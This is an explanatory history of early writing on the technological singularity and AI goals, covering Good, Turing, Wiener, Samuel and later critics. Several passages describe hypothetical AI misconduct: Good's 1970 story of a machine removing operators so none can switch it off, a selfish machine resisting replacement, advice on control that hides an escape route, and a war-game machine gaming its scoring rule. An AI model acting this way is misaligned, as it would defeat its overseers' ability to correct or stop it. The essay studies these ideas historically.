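# The neglect of AI alignment in early writing on the technological singularity

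## What do "singularity" and "alignment" mean, and who says that one literature neglected the other?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier models of the future stop working. AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence to pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. Between the 1950s and about 2000, the few mathematicians, roboticists, novelists and futurists who wrote about the singularity mostly gave far more space to when and how it would arrive than to what goals the machines would have, even though a great deal would depend on the goals of a machine that could outthink people and then improve itself. Later writers have accused the early AI researchers of a similar silence, and some call it a serious failure.

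### The singularity

The word "singularity" entered the subject through Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Just before this, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. The passage does not mention thinking machines, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Von Neumann's 1955 *Fortune* essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, points to the same kind of concern: industry had always had new territory to expand into, and the globe was now too small and too poorly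 organised for what technology could do.

The later sense comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who introduced the term in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it ten years later with the essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay quotes Ulam's recollection, but von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind. A singularity in Vinge's sense therefore does not strictly require AI, although most of the debate has been about AI.

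By 2007 people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, sorted them into three schools in a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first, which he linked to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change along smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions. The second, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what a smarter-than-human mind will do, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level. The third expects an intelligence explosion, in which improved minds improve minds further. Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong versions of these claims contradict one another. Anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 is describing a world that Vinge's school considers unpredictable, and on the third view progress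 would have outpaced that curve long before then.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, complaining of its "techno-utopian connotations", and wrote about the intelligence explosion instead. A writer's school also affects how much they are likely to say about goals. Writers who think superhuman minds are unpredictable in principle have little reason to discuss those minds' goals, while those who expect an intelligence explosion must assume the machines will have at least the goal of building better machines.

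### The intelligence explosion, step by step

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the explosion in a paper of 1965. The most careful statement of the reasoning came much later, from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

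1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, which was cautious by the standards of the subject. He also made each step conditional on nothing intervening to stop it.

The explosion comes from the third step. Suppose people build a machine that is better than any person at designing machines. It can then design a better machine than people can. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

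A related argument concerns speed alone. Suppose that computer designers need two years to double the speed of processors, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. After the first doubling, the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at the end of which speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers acknowledged, but he saw no reason to think that human minds are anywhere near the physical limit. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, since a machine can become faster without becoming cleverer. More recently, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divided an intelligence explosion by what the machines improve: their software, their chip technology, or chip production. Software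 has the shortest delays, and Forethought expects AI to take over that loop first.

The argument for an intelligence explosion can be challenged at several points. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that one can compare across very different systems. Skill at designing AI may not bring other skills with it. War or a shortage of resources could halt the process. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might decide not to build such machines, or the machines might not be motivated to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they had concluded that a successor was not in their interest. Machine goals therefore affect whether an explosion would happen, as well as whether it would be good for people.

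### Goals, control and a later word

A powerful machine can have a badly specified goal, or people can be unable to control it. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of thought about catastrophic risk from AI, John Burden and colleagues (2023) imagine a system that is given the task of solving world hunger and kills people when they become hungry. This reduces the number of hungry people, but it is a failure of goal specification, which means stating an objective so that pursuing it produces what the makers wanted. Control concerns whether anyone can stop the machine after the first death. A working off switch gives operators control even over a machine with a terrible goal, while a machine with no off switch is outside anyone's control but does no harm as long as its goal is perfect.

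The explosion adds a difficulty, because each machine in the chain sets the goals of the next. Chalmers noted that even values everyone approved of at the start might not survive to AI++. In an emergency, for instance, saving the world might require building a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right.

The literature's vocabulary is inconsistent on this point. Bostrom distinguished "motivation selection", which covers ways of giving a machine suitable goals, from "capability control", which covers ways of limiting what it can do, such as sealing it off from the world. He grouped both under "the control problem", a broader use of "control" than the one here. Vinge used "confinement" both for locking a machine away and for building rules into its mind. Chalmers separated internal constraints on a machine from external ones, and his internal constraints include building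 a machine with no goals of its own.

"Alignment" became the standard word only in the 2010s. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or group, which may be all of humanity. They describe the problem as a refinement of much older fears about creations turning on their creators, as in *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Yudkowsky had been writing about "Friendly AI" since about 2000, while Chalmers wrote of constraining values and Bostrom of loading them. Researchers still study goal specification under its own name. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "Specification & Validation: Defining the system's purpose" among the parts of building trustworthy systems. Whether the author of a book from 1965 or 1988 asked what goals a machine would have, and how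 anyone could settle them in advance, is therefore better evidence than whether the book contains the word "alignment".

### The charge of neglect

Luke Muehlhauser made the complaint in 2012, when he was running the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found it "rather alarming" that the early AI scientists who expected to succeed between the 1950s and the 1970s had shown so little interest in safety. He thought people were lucky that those scientists had misjudged the difficulty, because humanity would probably have been unprepared if they had been right. The dates matter because a researcher who expects success in three hundred years can reasonably leave safety to somebody else, but some of these researchers expected it within their own careers. Bostrom quotes Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that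 machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

In his own version of the claim, Bostrom says that the pioneers of AI thought human-level machines were close but mostly never considered that machines might surpass that level. He adds that they "gave no lip service—let alone serious thought—to any safety concern", and calls this gap astonishing even by the low standards of technology assessment at the time.

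That wording is stronger than his evidence. The sentence before it has the qualification "for the most part", and an endnote to that sentence lists exceptions: Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, in 1960; the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, in an interview that appeared in a book of 1979; Good, in 1970 and 1982; and Minsky, in 1984. Minsky was one of the founders of the field, so "no lip service" cannot be true of the whole group over its whole career. But 1984 was nearly thirty years after the Dartmouth workshop where the field began. The exceptions therefore leave a narrower but still serious claim about most of the pioneers in the early decades. A similar exchange appears in *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks*, an online forum question in which the person asking could see no obvious reason why nobody wrote a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. A reply named Alan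 Turing, Good, Minsky and Wiener.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom were both speaking mainly about AI researchers, who overlap only partly with the people who wrote about the singularity. Chalmers remarked that academics had largely ignored the singularity, and that people discussed it in popular books, on internet forums and at independent workshops. The first half of Bostrom's complaint cannot apply to the singularity writers, because anyone who described an intelligence explosion had already imagined machines more intelligent than humans. If those writers also passed over the question of goals, their silence is more puzzling than the researchers', because a failure to imagine such machines cannot explain it.

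A similar charge appears within the singularity literature itself. Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Burden and colleagues are gentler: they regard most thinking about the problem before 2000 as extremely speculative, but also as an important influence on the people who later had the tools to make it rigorous. Whether "neglect" is a fair word for what the early writers did, given what they could have known, is a further dispute that requires examining their texts first.

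### Four levels of treatment

Hardly any of these authors ignored alignment completely, so "neglect" is too blunt a word for comparing them. The scale below was created for this reference. The hunger example shows how its levels differ.

1. The author states that machines may take over. (Machines will one day run the food supply, and everything else, without us.)
2. The author states that the machines' goals decide the outcome. (Whether people eat or starve will depend on what those machines aim at.)
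3. The author explains why goals are hard to set or to keep. (A machine can "end hunger" by killing the hungry, or it can build a successor that does not share the aim.)
4. The author proposes a method or a research programme. (Here is how a machine might learn what people mean by ending hunger, or here are the problems to solve before anyone builds it.)

The following sections place each author on this scale. The level depends on the furthest point a text reaches, whatever its length or mood. A single clause is enough to reach level 2, and level 1 can include both a whole book about human extinction and a cheerful forecast that machines will look after everyone. The scale's steps come from questions that alignment researchers asked later, so it is biased towards authors who happened to ask them early. It also measures only the treatment of goals, so an author who argued closely about control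 can still rank low.

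## What did I. J. Good say about the goals of an ultraintelligent machine?

Good first wrote about machines outthinking people in 1951 and was still revising his view of them in 1998. Most later writers know him for one paragraph from 1965. He wrote several times about what goals such machines would have, usually in a sentence or two, and his answers changed.

During the Second World War, Good worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers read German messages with some of the earliest electronic computers. James Barrat, who interviewed Good's friends for a book, writes in an excerpt from it, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that the two men talked there about intelligent machines. The earliest hint in print concerns only a machine's ability. In his *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) remarked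 that a machine would probably go from inferior to superior once it could do its own programming.

### The aim of serving human beings

Good (1959) raised the question of a machine's goals in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research report based on a lecture he gave in December 1958. Most of it discusses the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise patterns. On the last page of the text, Good wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. "The important thing", he wrote, "will be to give them the aim of serving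 human beings."

This already reaches level 2 on the scale, six years before the paragraph that made Good famous. But he did not say how anyone would give a machine an aim, or what would count as serving people. His definition of learning in the same report takes the aim as given. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it improves the procedure in the light of experience. In what Good called learning of type II, it also improves its method of modifying the procedure, and higher types continue the pattern. No type of learning changes the aim, so somebody has to supply it from outside.

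Good also expected artificial brains to be of little use until they came close to a critical size, after which a great many excellent ones would appear almost at once. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He did not consider that it might also bring the intelligence explosion forward. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which puts its arrival between about 1972 and 1988.

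### Missiles, selfish machines and the United Nations

In 1962, Good published a short chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in a collection of speculative essays that he edited. He wrote that machines could give useful political and economic advice if "properly 'motivated'". They would need to, because they would also cause problems: overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once robots did the work.

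Good then considered the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile example is a good answer to the objection as stated, since it separates goal-directed behaviour from feeling, and a missile's effect on people depends on its behaviour. But the example doesn't show that a machine's motives would be proper ones, since a homing missile will follow a friendly aircraft as readily as an enemy one if its sensor picks up the wrong signal.

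In the chapter, Good also considered a selfish machine, which might refuse to design a better machine because it did not want to be replaced. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He treated selfishness as an obstacle to the intelligence explosion and did not discuss what else a selfish machine might do as it kept growing.

Good proposed that there should sooner or later be a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought conflict was still avoidable. The machines could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to join together into one, which might lead to world government. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal for UN control, since the machines would be rearranging world politics between themselves,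 and Good did not ask whether either government would agree. The tone is light ("Oracles of the world unite!"), so it would be unfair to treat the passage as a worked-out plan, although he did give 1978 as the date for all this.

Two smaller remarks in the chapter come closer to explaining why goals might be hard to set. Good thought that, now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems, it was becoming less convincing to offer the common reassurance that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do. In a note he added that reinforcement, the strengthening or weakening of a machine's responses by reward and punishment, was liable to produce decisions whose logic the designers did not fully understand. Together, these remarks suggest that a machine trained by reward might end up with aims that nobody chose. But Good applied the point only to a machine's judgements, not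 to its motives, so the chapter stays at level 2.

### The monograph of 1965

Good's best-known work on the subject, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good hardly defended that sentence in the paper, beyond saying later that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat connects it with the nuclear arms race and with Good's wartime memory of computers helping to defeat a mortal enemy. The claim affects everything that follows about safety, because if survival depends on building the machine early, delaying it to work on safeguards is also a risk.

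Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

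Immediately afterwards, Good called it curious that people so seldom made "this point" outside science fiction. He may have meant the condition or the whole argument about a last invention. He doesn't clarify which in the next paragraph, where he returns to the selfish machine that refuses to design its successor and dismisses the problem as he had in 1962.

He then tried to put a price on the machine. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain", and Good suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would actually spend more than a "millikeynes", about £100 million. On these figures the spending is worthwhile if it buys even one chance in a billion of success:

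£10⁸ ÷ £10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹

That result holds only if the machine's expected value is positive. Suppose the machine is worth plus one megakeynes if it turns out well and minus one if it turns out badly, and that the probability of the bad outcome is *p*. Its expected value is then (1 − 2*p*) megakeynes, which is negative when *p* is above one half, however cheap the machine is to build. If human extinction is a larger loss than indefinite survival is a gain, the expected value becomes negative at a smaller *p*. The case for building early therefore depends on a probability that Good never estimated. He did name the bad outcome, that the human race would become "redundant", and listed it with other ethical problems, such as whether a machine could feel pain and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

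Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be largely an artificial neural network. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He wanted it to have senses and perhaps artificial limbs, so that a human teacher could follow what it was doing. Reinforcement is the closest the monograph comes to a method for making a machine docile, since parents use reward and punishment to shape what children want as well as what they know. But Good used it to explain how the machine would learn language and the meanings of words. He also discussed the principle of maximising expected utility, without suggesting it as a way to state a machine's goals.

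The contents list shows how he divided the 58 pages.

| Subject | Pages (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 |
| Ultraintelligent machines and their value | 4 |
| Communication | 3 |
| Recall and information retrieval | 11 |
| Neural assemblies | 20 |
| Meaning | 7 |
| Conclusions | 2 |
| Mathematical appendix | 3 |
| References | 6 |

The neural assemblies are groups of brain cells that fire together, and Good took each one to embody a single thought. Apart from the opening sentence and scattered remarks on training, he discussed goals, control or danger only in the four pages on the machines and their value. Most of that section concerns other things, including chess programs and miniature radio transmitters. The discussion comes to about 250 words, or half a page, on a generous count that includes the selfish machine and the ethics of dismantling. Good gave considerably more space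 to how a central region of the brain might stop activity from spreading through the whole cortex, which is a different problem of control.

Good cared more about the problem than the half page he gave it suggests. He called his remarks on the social consequences "very real and urgent", but the monograph is mainly a theory of the brain, meant to help people who might build an artificial one. He did little work on the problem itself. The monograph has a detailed theory of how a machine might remember a word, but only one clause about how people might keep the machine under control.

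### Can people ask the machine how to control it?

Barrat takes the condition about docility to mean that Good did not expect people to discover how to control the machine themselves, and that the machine would have to tell them. On this reading, the proposal looks circular. People need the machine's advice because they do not know how to control it, but they can rely on that advice only if the machine is docile, in which case they already largely control it. A machine that was not docile could refuse to answer. It could also give an answer that looked helpful but left it a way to escape control, and people might not notice.

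The word "enough" partly resolves this difficulty, because docility may come in degrees and may not last. If people brought up the machine like a child, it might be obedient at first and become less so as it grew more capable. While it was still obedient, it could explain how to keep it obedient later. I think this is the most sensible reading of the clause, although Good did not say so explicitly.

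Even so, someone has to check the machine's advice on control. Good's 1962 chapter described a program's proof that an isosceles triangle AOB has equal base angles. The proof compares the triangle with itself read backwards, as BOA. The two are congruent, so the angles match. Good offered this as a case where a program's proof was better than one its programmers would have thought of, and anybody can confirm it in a minute. Advice on control would be much harder to confirm, because it would be a prediction about how a machine far cleverer than the people checking it will behave in situations that have not yet arisen. The machine making the prediction would also have an interest in the result.

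Good's condition concerns how to keep "it", the first machine, under control. But ultraintelligent machines will design the further machines that make up the explosion, and Good had already written in his introduction, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A method that works on the first machine might be useless on the third. In 1959 he had at least proposed giving the machines a particular aim, which they might pass on, but in 1965 he relied on the first machine's docility and did not say whether its successors would inherit it.

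### How the condition dropped out of quotations

Good himself was the first to leave out the "provided that" condition. In his conclusions, he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, and would be the last invention people need to make.

Later writers have often made the same cut. Barrat complains that the condition and the sentence about survival "almost always get left out". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of such machines, quotes the famous paragraph but puts a full stop after "make", without an ellipsis to show that the sentence continues. The quotation website organism.earth stops at the same word. However, Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include the condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, an article for a university ethics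 centre. Barrat's "almost always" may be right, but these few examples can't establish it.

MIRI quotes Good to define the intelligence explosion, and the definition doesn't need the condition that was cut. The cut doesn't show indifference to control, since the same document argues that a superintelligence with the wrong motivations could exterminate humanity, and that neither sealing it off nor adding rules against harm would be likely to work. But anyone who knows Good only from the shortened quotation will think he made his forecast without reservations.

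Luke Muehlhauser, who accused the early AI scientists of taking little interest in safety, treated Good more fully. His timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under the username lukeprog (2012), lists the 1965 monograph only as a cross-reference and so omits the condition, but it quotes the 1959 sentence about serving human beings and long passages from 1970 about motivation. When Barrat quotes Good's 1962 chapter on machines that could give political advice, he replaces the words "properly 'motivated'" with an ellipsis.

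### Why switching off the power may fail

Vinge complained that Good did not pursue the disturbing consequences of the intelligence explosion. That complaint fits the monograph much better than it fits Good's next article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), which surveyed the history and likely future of computing. Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but this time he stressed its dangers and answered people who thought that operators could always cut the power.

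Good told a story in which an ultraintelligent machine begins by recommending who its operators should be. It recommends paying them well, and it may choose older men who will not worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary it later has them imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machines' motives as closely as they can, just as they ought to watch politicians' motives.

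The switch works throughout this story, but the machine removes the people who might use it. Most of the early steps are recommendations that a sensible employer could accept. This makes the argument stronger than one in which the machine seizes power by force, because the machine needs only the advisory role that Good gave his oracles in 1962. The argument's weakness is that Good assumed, without giving a reason, that the machine would want to stay on. Later writers argued that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

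The article improves on the monograph by moving from control to goals, since a machine's motives matter if the switch may fail. But it explains only why a machine is hard to stop and gives no reason why its goals are hard to set, so it remains at level 2 on the scale. The comparison with politicians also suggests watching a machine's behaviour after it has been given power, which would be late for a machine that chooses its own helpers.

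Good called for an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so enormous, for good or ill, that it was not too early to discuss them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he said this was his main reason for raising the matter. The Singularity Institute, which eventually took up a similar task, opened in 2000.

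In the article, Good did not regard a takeover as the worst possible outcome. If people died out and the machines could not be conscious, the machines' society might continue in complex ways with nobody there to be interested in it. Good gave this "zombie" world a utility of zero. He thought it preferable to many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few enjoyed luxury, because he gave those societies a utility below zero. His reasoning is consistent, but it compares the machines' world with the worst human societies. Ending up with a utility of zero would be a very large loss if the alternative were a decent society that could have lasted for thousands of years.

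### Teaching a machine ethics

Good made his most developed proposal about goals in his 1982 paper *Ethical Machines*. He imagined giving a machine many examples of conduct that people regard as ethical, along with examples of people debating ethics. The machine would work out general principles from these examples that it could apply to new cases, so nobody would have to write the principles down in advance.

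Good explained why this might be necessary. As lukeprog quotes him, the philosophical problems were "nowhere near solution" after 2,500 years, and Good asked whether people had to solve them before they could design an adequate ethical machine. This takes him to level 3, because it explains why goals are hard to set. The people setting them don't agree on what they want and can't fully state it. Learning from examples is a method, which takes him to level 4. He only sketches it, but it finally gives the "aim of serving human beings" some content, drawn from what people do and how they argue about it.

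A longer treatment of Good's proposal would have had to address two difficulties. People disagree about which conduct is ethical, so whoever chooses the examples has a lot of influence over the result. A machine could also become very good at predicting what people would call ethical without being inclined to act on it, just as a successful con artist understands other people's moral expectations without following them.

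Good also mentioned an alternative that he thought nobody could rule out: building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same weakness as his 1965 condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Until the machine delivered its ethics, people would depend on its already being well behaved. The plan to learn from examples avoids some of this dependence, because the examples exist before the machine does.

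### "Survival" or "extinction"

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In a passage that Barrat quotes, Good recalls writing the monograph's opening sentence during the Cold War and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

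The evidence for this change of mind is decent but thin. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and the account rests on Barrat, who got his copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since 1980. Before she found the document, she had told him from memory that Good had changed his mind. The two sentences that the passage quotes from the monograph match the original. Barrat is less careful about dates. He writes that IBM asked Good to assess the perceptron in 1960 and that the idea of the intelligence explosion came two years later, but Good had lectured on both in December 1958. These errors give no particular reason to doubt a document he was copying out, though its word "suspects" is cautious.

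In 1962, Good expected the American and Russian machines to settle their countries' rivalry by joining together. By 1998, he thought that rivalry between countries would stop anyone from holding the machines back, and he gave this as the reason for his conclusion. The passage does not mention docility, the aim of serving human beings, or the examples from which a machine might learn ethics.

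## Who else had described the danger of wrongly specified goals before 1990?

Alan Turing, Good's colleague at Bletchley Park, said in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951 that thinking machines might overtake people. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) examines this talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", and another that Turing gave that year. Turing said that people might keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but would still feel humbled as a species. He compared being overtaken by machines to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and thought that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years.

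In "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing went further. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". At some stage, people should therefore expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. (This prediction is from 1951 and does not appear in Turing's more famous paper of 1950, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence".)

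Turing did not say what the machines would do with their control or what their goals would be, so both talks stay at level 1 on the scale. Gonçalves reads the talks as serious satire of intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. On this reading, Turing hoped that machines taught by ordinary individuals would spread power more widely. If so, he was more interested in which people would lose their authority than in what the machines' goals would be.

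### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949, he drafted an essay for the *New York Times* predicting that machines would do what people ask, "not what we ought to ask them to do", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. The editor rejected two drafts, and Wiener declined to combine them into a third.

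Wiener (1960) published the full argument eleven years later in the journal *Science*. He began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by disputing the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this to mean they could step in and change a machine's course whenever they liked.

Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest such program gives a numerical weight to features of the board, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its past games, looks for the weights that best separate its wins from its losses and draws, and then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program was markedly better than its programmer. The programmer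 had chosen the features but not the final weights, and could not foresee the tactics that came from them.

Wiener acknowledged that these programs were clumsy in the endgame, because most of them kept the same strategy when few pieces were left. He also expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. His argument requires only that a machine be faster than people at one task, so it applies long before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine.

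Wiener accepted that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but they might understand it only after the machine had finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. An operator with a working off switch is equally helpless if he doesn't find out in time that he should use it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In Good's 1970 story, by contrast, the machine gets rid of the people who might switch it off.

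Speed would matter less if the machine were pursuing the right goal. Wiener used the example of nuclear war to show how it might pursue the wrong one. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. The programmers would have to use a war game, with rules for who wins. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

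Suppose, for example, that the game gives one point for each enemy missile destroyed and deducts nothing for cities lost at home. A plan that destroys 100 missiles and loses every city would score higher than a plan that destroys 90 and loses none. The machine would choose the first plan because it had learned the game perfectly, not because it had malfunctioned or rebelled. The programmers may have left the cities out of the scoring because protecting them seemed too obvious to mention.

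Wiener pointed out that people had told stories about this kind of failure for centuries. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know how to make it stop. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son in a factory. In both stories the magic carries out the request literally. Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they must first be sure they have given it the goal they actually want, not "a colorful imitation of it".

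Wiener also used a less convincing comparison, with slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener imagined a clever Greek slave who came to dominate a duller Roman master. But a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, while the war machine has only the objective its programmers gave it. Wiener moved between the two comparisons without noting this difference, which left him open to attack.

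Wiener returned to the war game in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a few weeks before his death. The criterion for winning, he said, must be "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want". He proposed that the military build systems to work out what would happen if somebody pushed the button in many different circumstances, and to warn people when not to push it. This is sensible advice about control, and it would leave the decision to people, but it does not explain how to state a purpose correctly. In the 1960 paper he asked only that people's understanding of machines keep pace with what the machines can do. Wiener belongs at level 3 because he explained very clearly why goals are hard to set but offered no method for setting them.

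### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a reply in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put into it comes out. He wrote that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones it derives from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or consider human will an illusion.

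Samuel knew the program better than anyone and had good reasons for his view. Every change in its weights followed a rule he had written. It could surprise him with a move, but it could not take up chess, refuse to play, or object when he switched it off, because no rule led from winning at checkers to any of those things. He also reasonably worried that if people talk as though a machine has a will, the programmer and the employer can avoid responsibility for what it does. Robert Fano, a professor of engineering at MIT, made a similar point in the pages around Wiener's 1964 interview when he compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in the hands of an irresponsible person.

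This is a good answer to the comparison with the Greek slave, but not to the war game, because Samuel's description fits the machine in that example exactly. The machine derived its strategy entirely from a scoring rule and other rules that its programmers had put in. If a machine has only the intentions that somebody specified in advance, specifying the right ones matters a great deal, as Wiener concluded. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" make the problem worse, since a programmer may never have considered the ones that follow from an objective, and might reject them if he saw them.

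The two men were partly using "put in" in different senses. Samuel meant that the programmer supplies the objective and the rules, while Wiener denied that in doing so the programmer also supplies, or even foresees, the results. Both claims were true of Samuel's program.

Samuel's argument also assumes that people can specify their intentions in advance, which there was already some reason to doubt. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, quoted two MIT researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, on how people recognise patterns. They wrote that a person often doesn't know his own basis for classifying what he sees, because "it is too complex to be specified explicitly". They were discussing perception, but a person may well have the same difficulty specifying what he considers a good outcome, including everything he would want a war machine to protect.

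Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on Wiener's early-1950s paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in later years. He thought events had shown that Wiener's fears were largely unjustified.

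In the paper Samuel liked, Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. Samuel quoted this and said it was still valid. But a war game with a badly chosen scoring rule is such an embodiment, so by 1981 Samuel had endorsed the premise that Wiener's later warning depends on. His appeal to events is partly fair, since computers had done much good by then and had not destroyed any country. But Wiener's warning was about fast machines that people could not interrupt, and in 1981 people still checked most of what computers did before acting on it.

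Anyone writing about ultraintelligent machines after 1960 could have found this exchange in one of the most widely read scientific journals. Good had even been in touch with Wiener, and his 1959 report passed on something Wiener had told him about the origins of a famous theory of nerve cells. Yet someone who studied the subject closely could still miss Wiener. A 2012 timeline of early ideas about AI risk by lukeprog, who called it incomplete, has no entry for him.

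### Obedient machines in fiction

Many people first met the idea of dangerous machines in stories. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey from Ithaca College, identifies an early theme in which machines develop a consciousness and turn on their makers, and traces it to Butler in 1872. Samuel's reply works well against such stories, but not against those in which the machines do as they are told, and science fiction had several of those by 1960.

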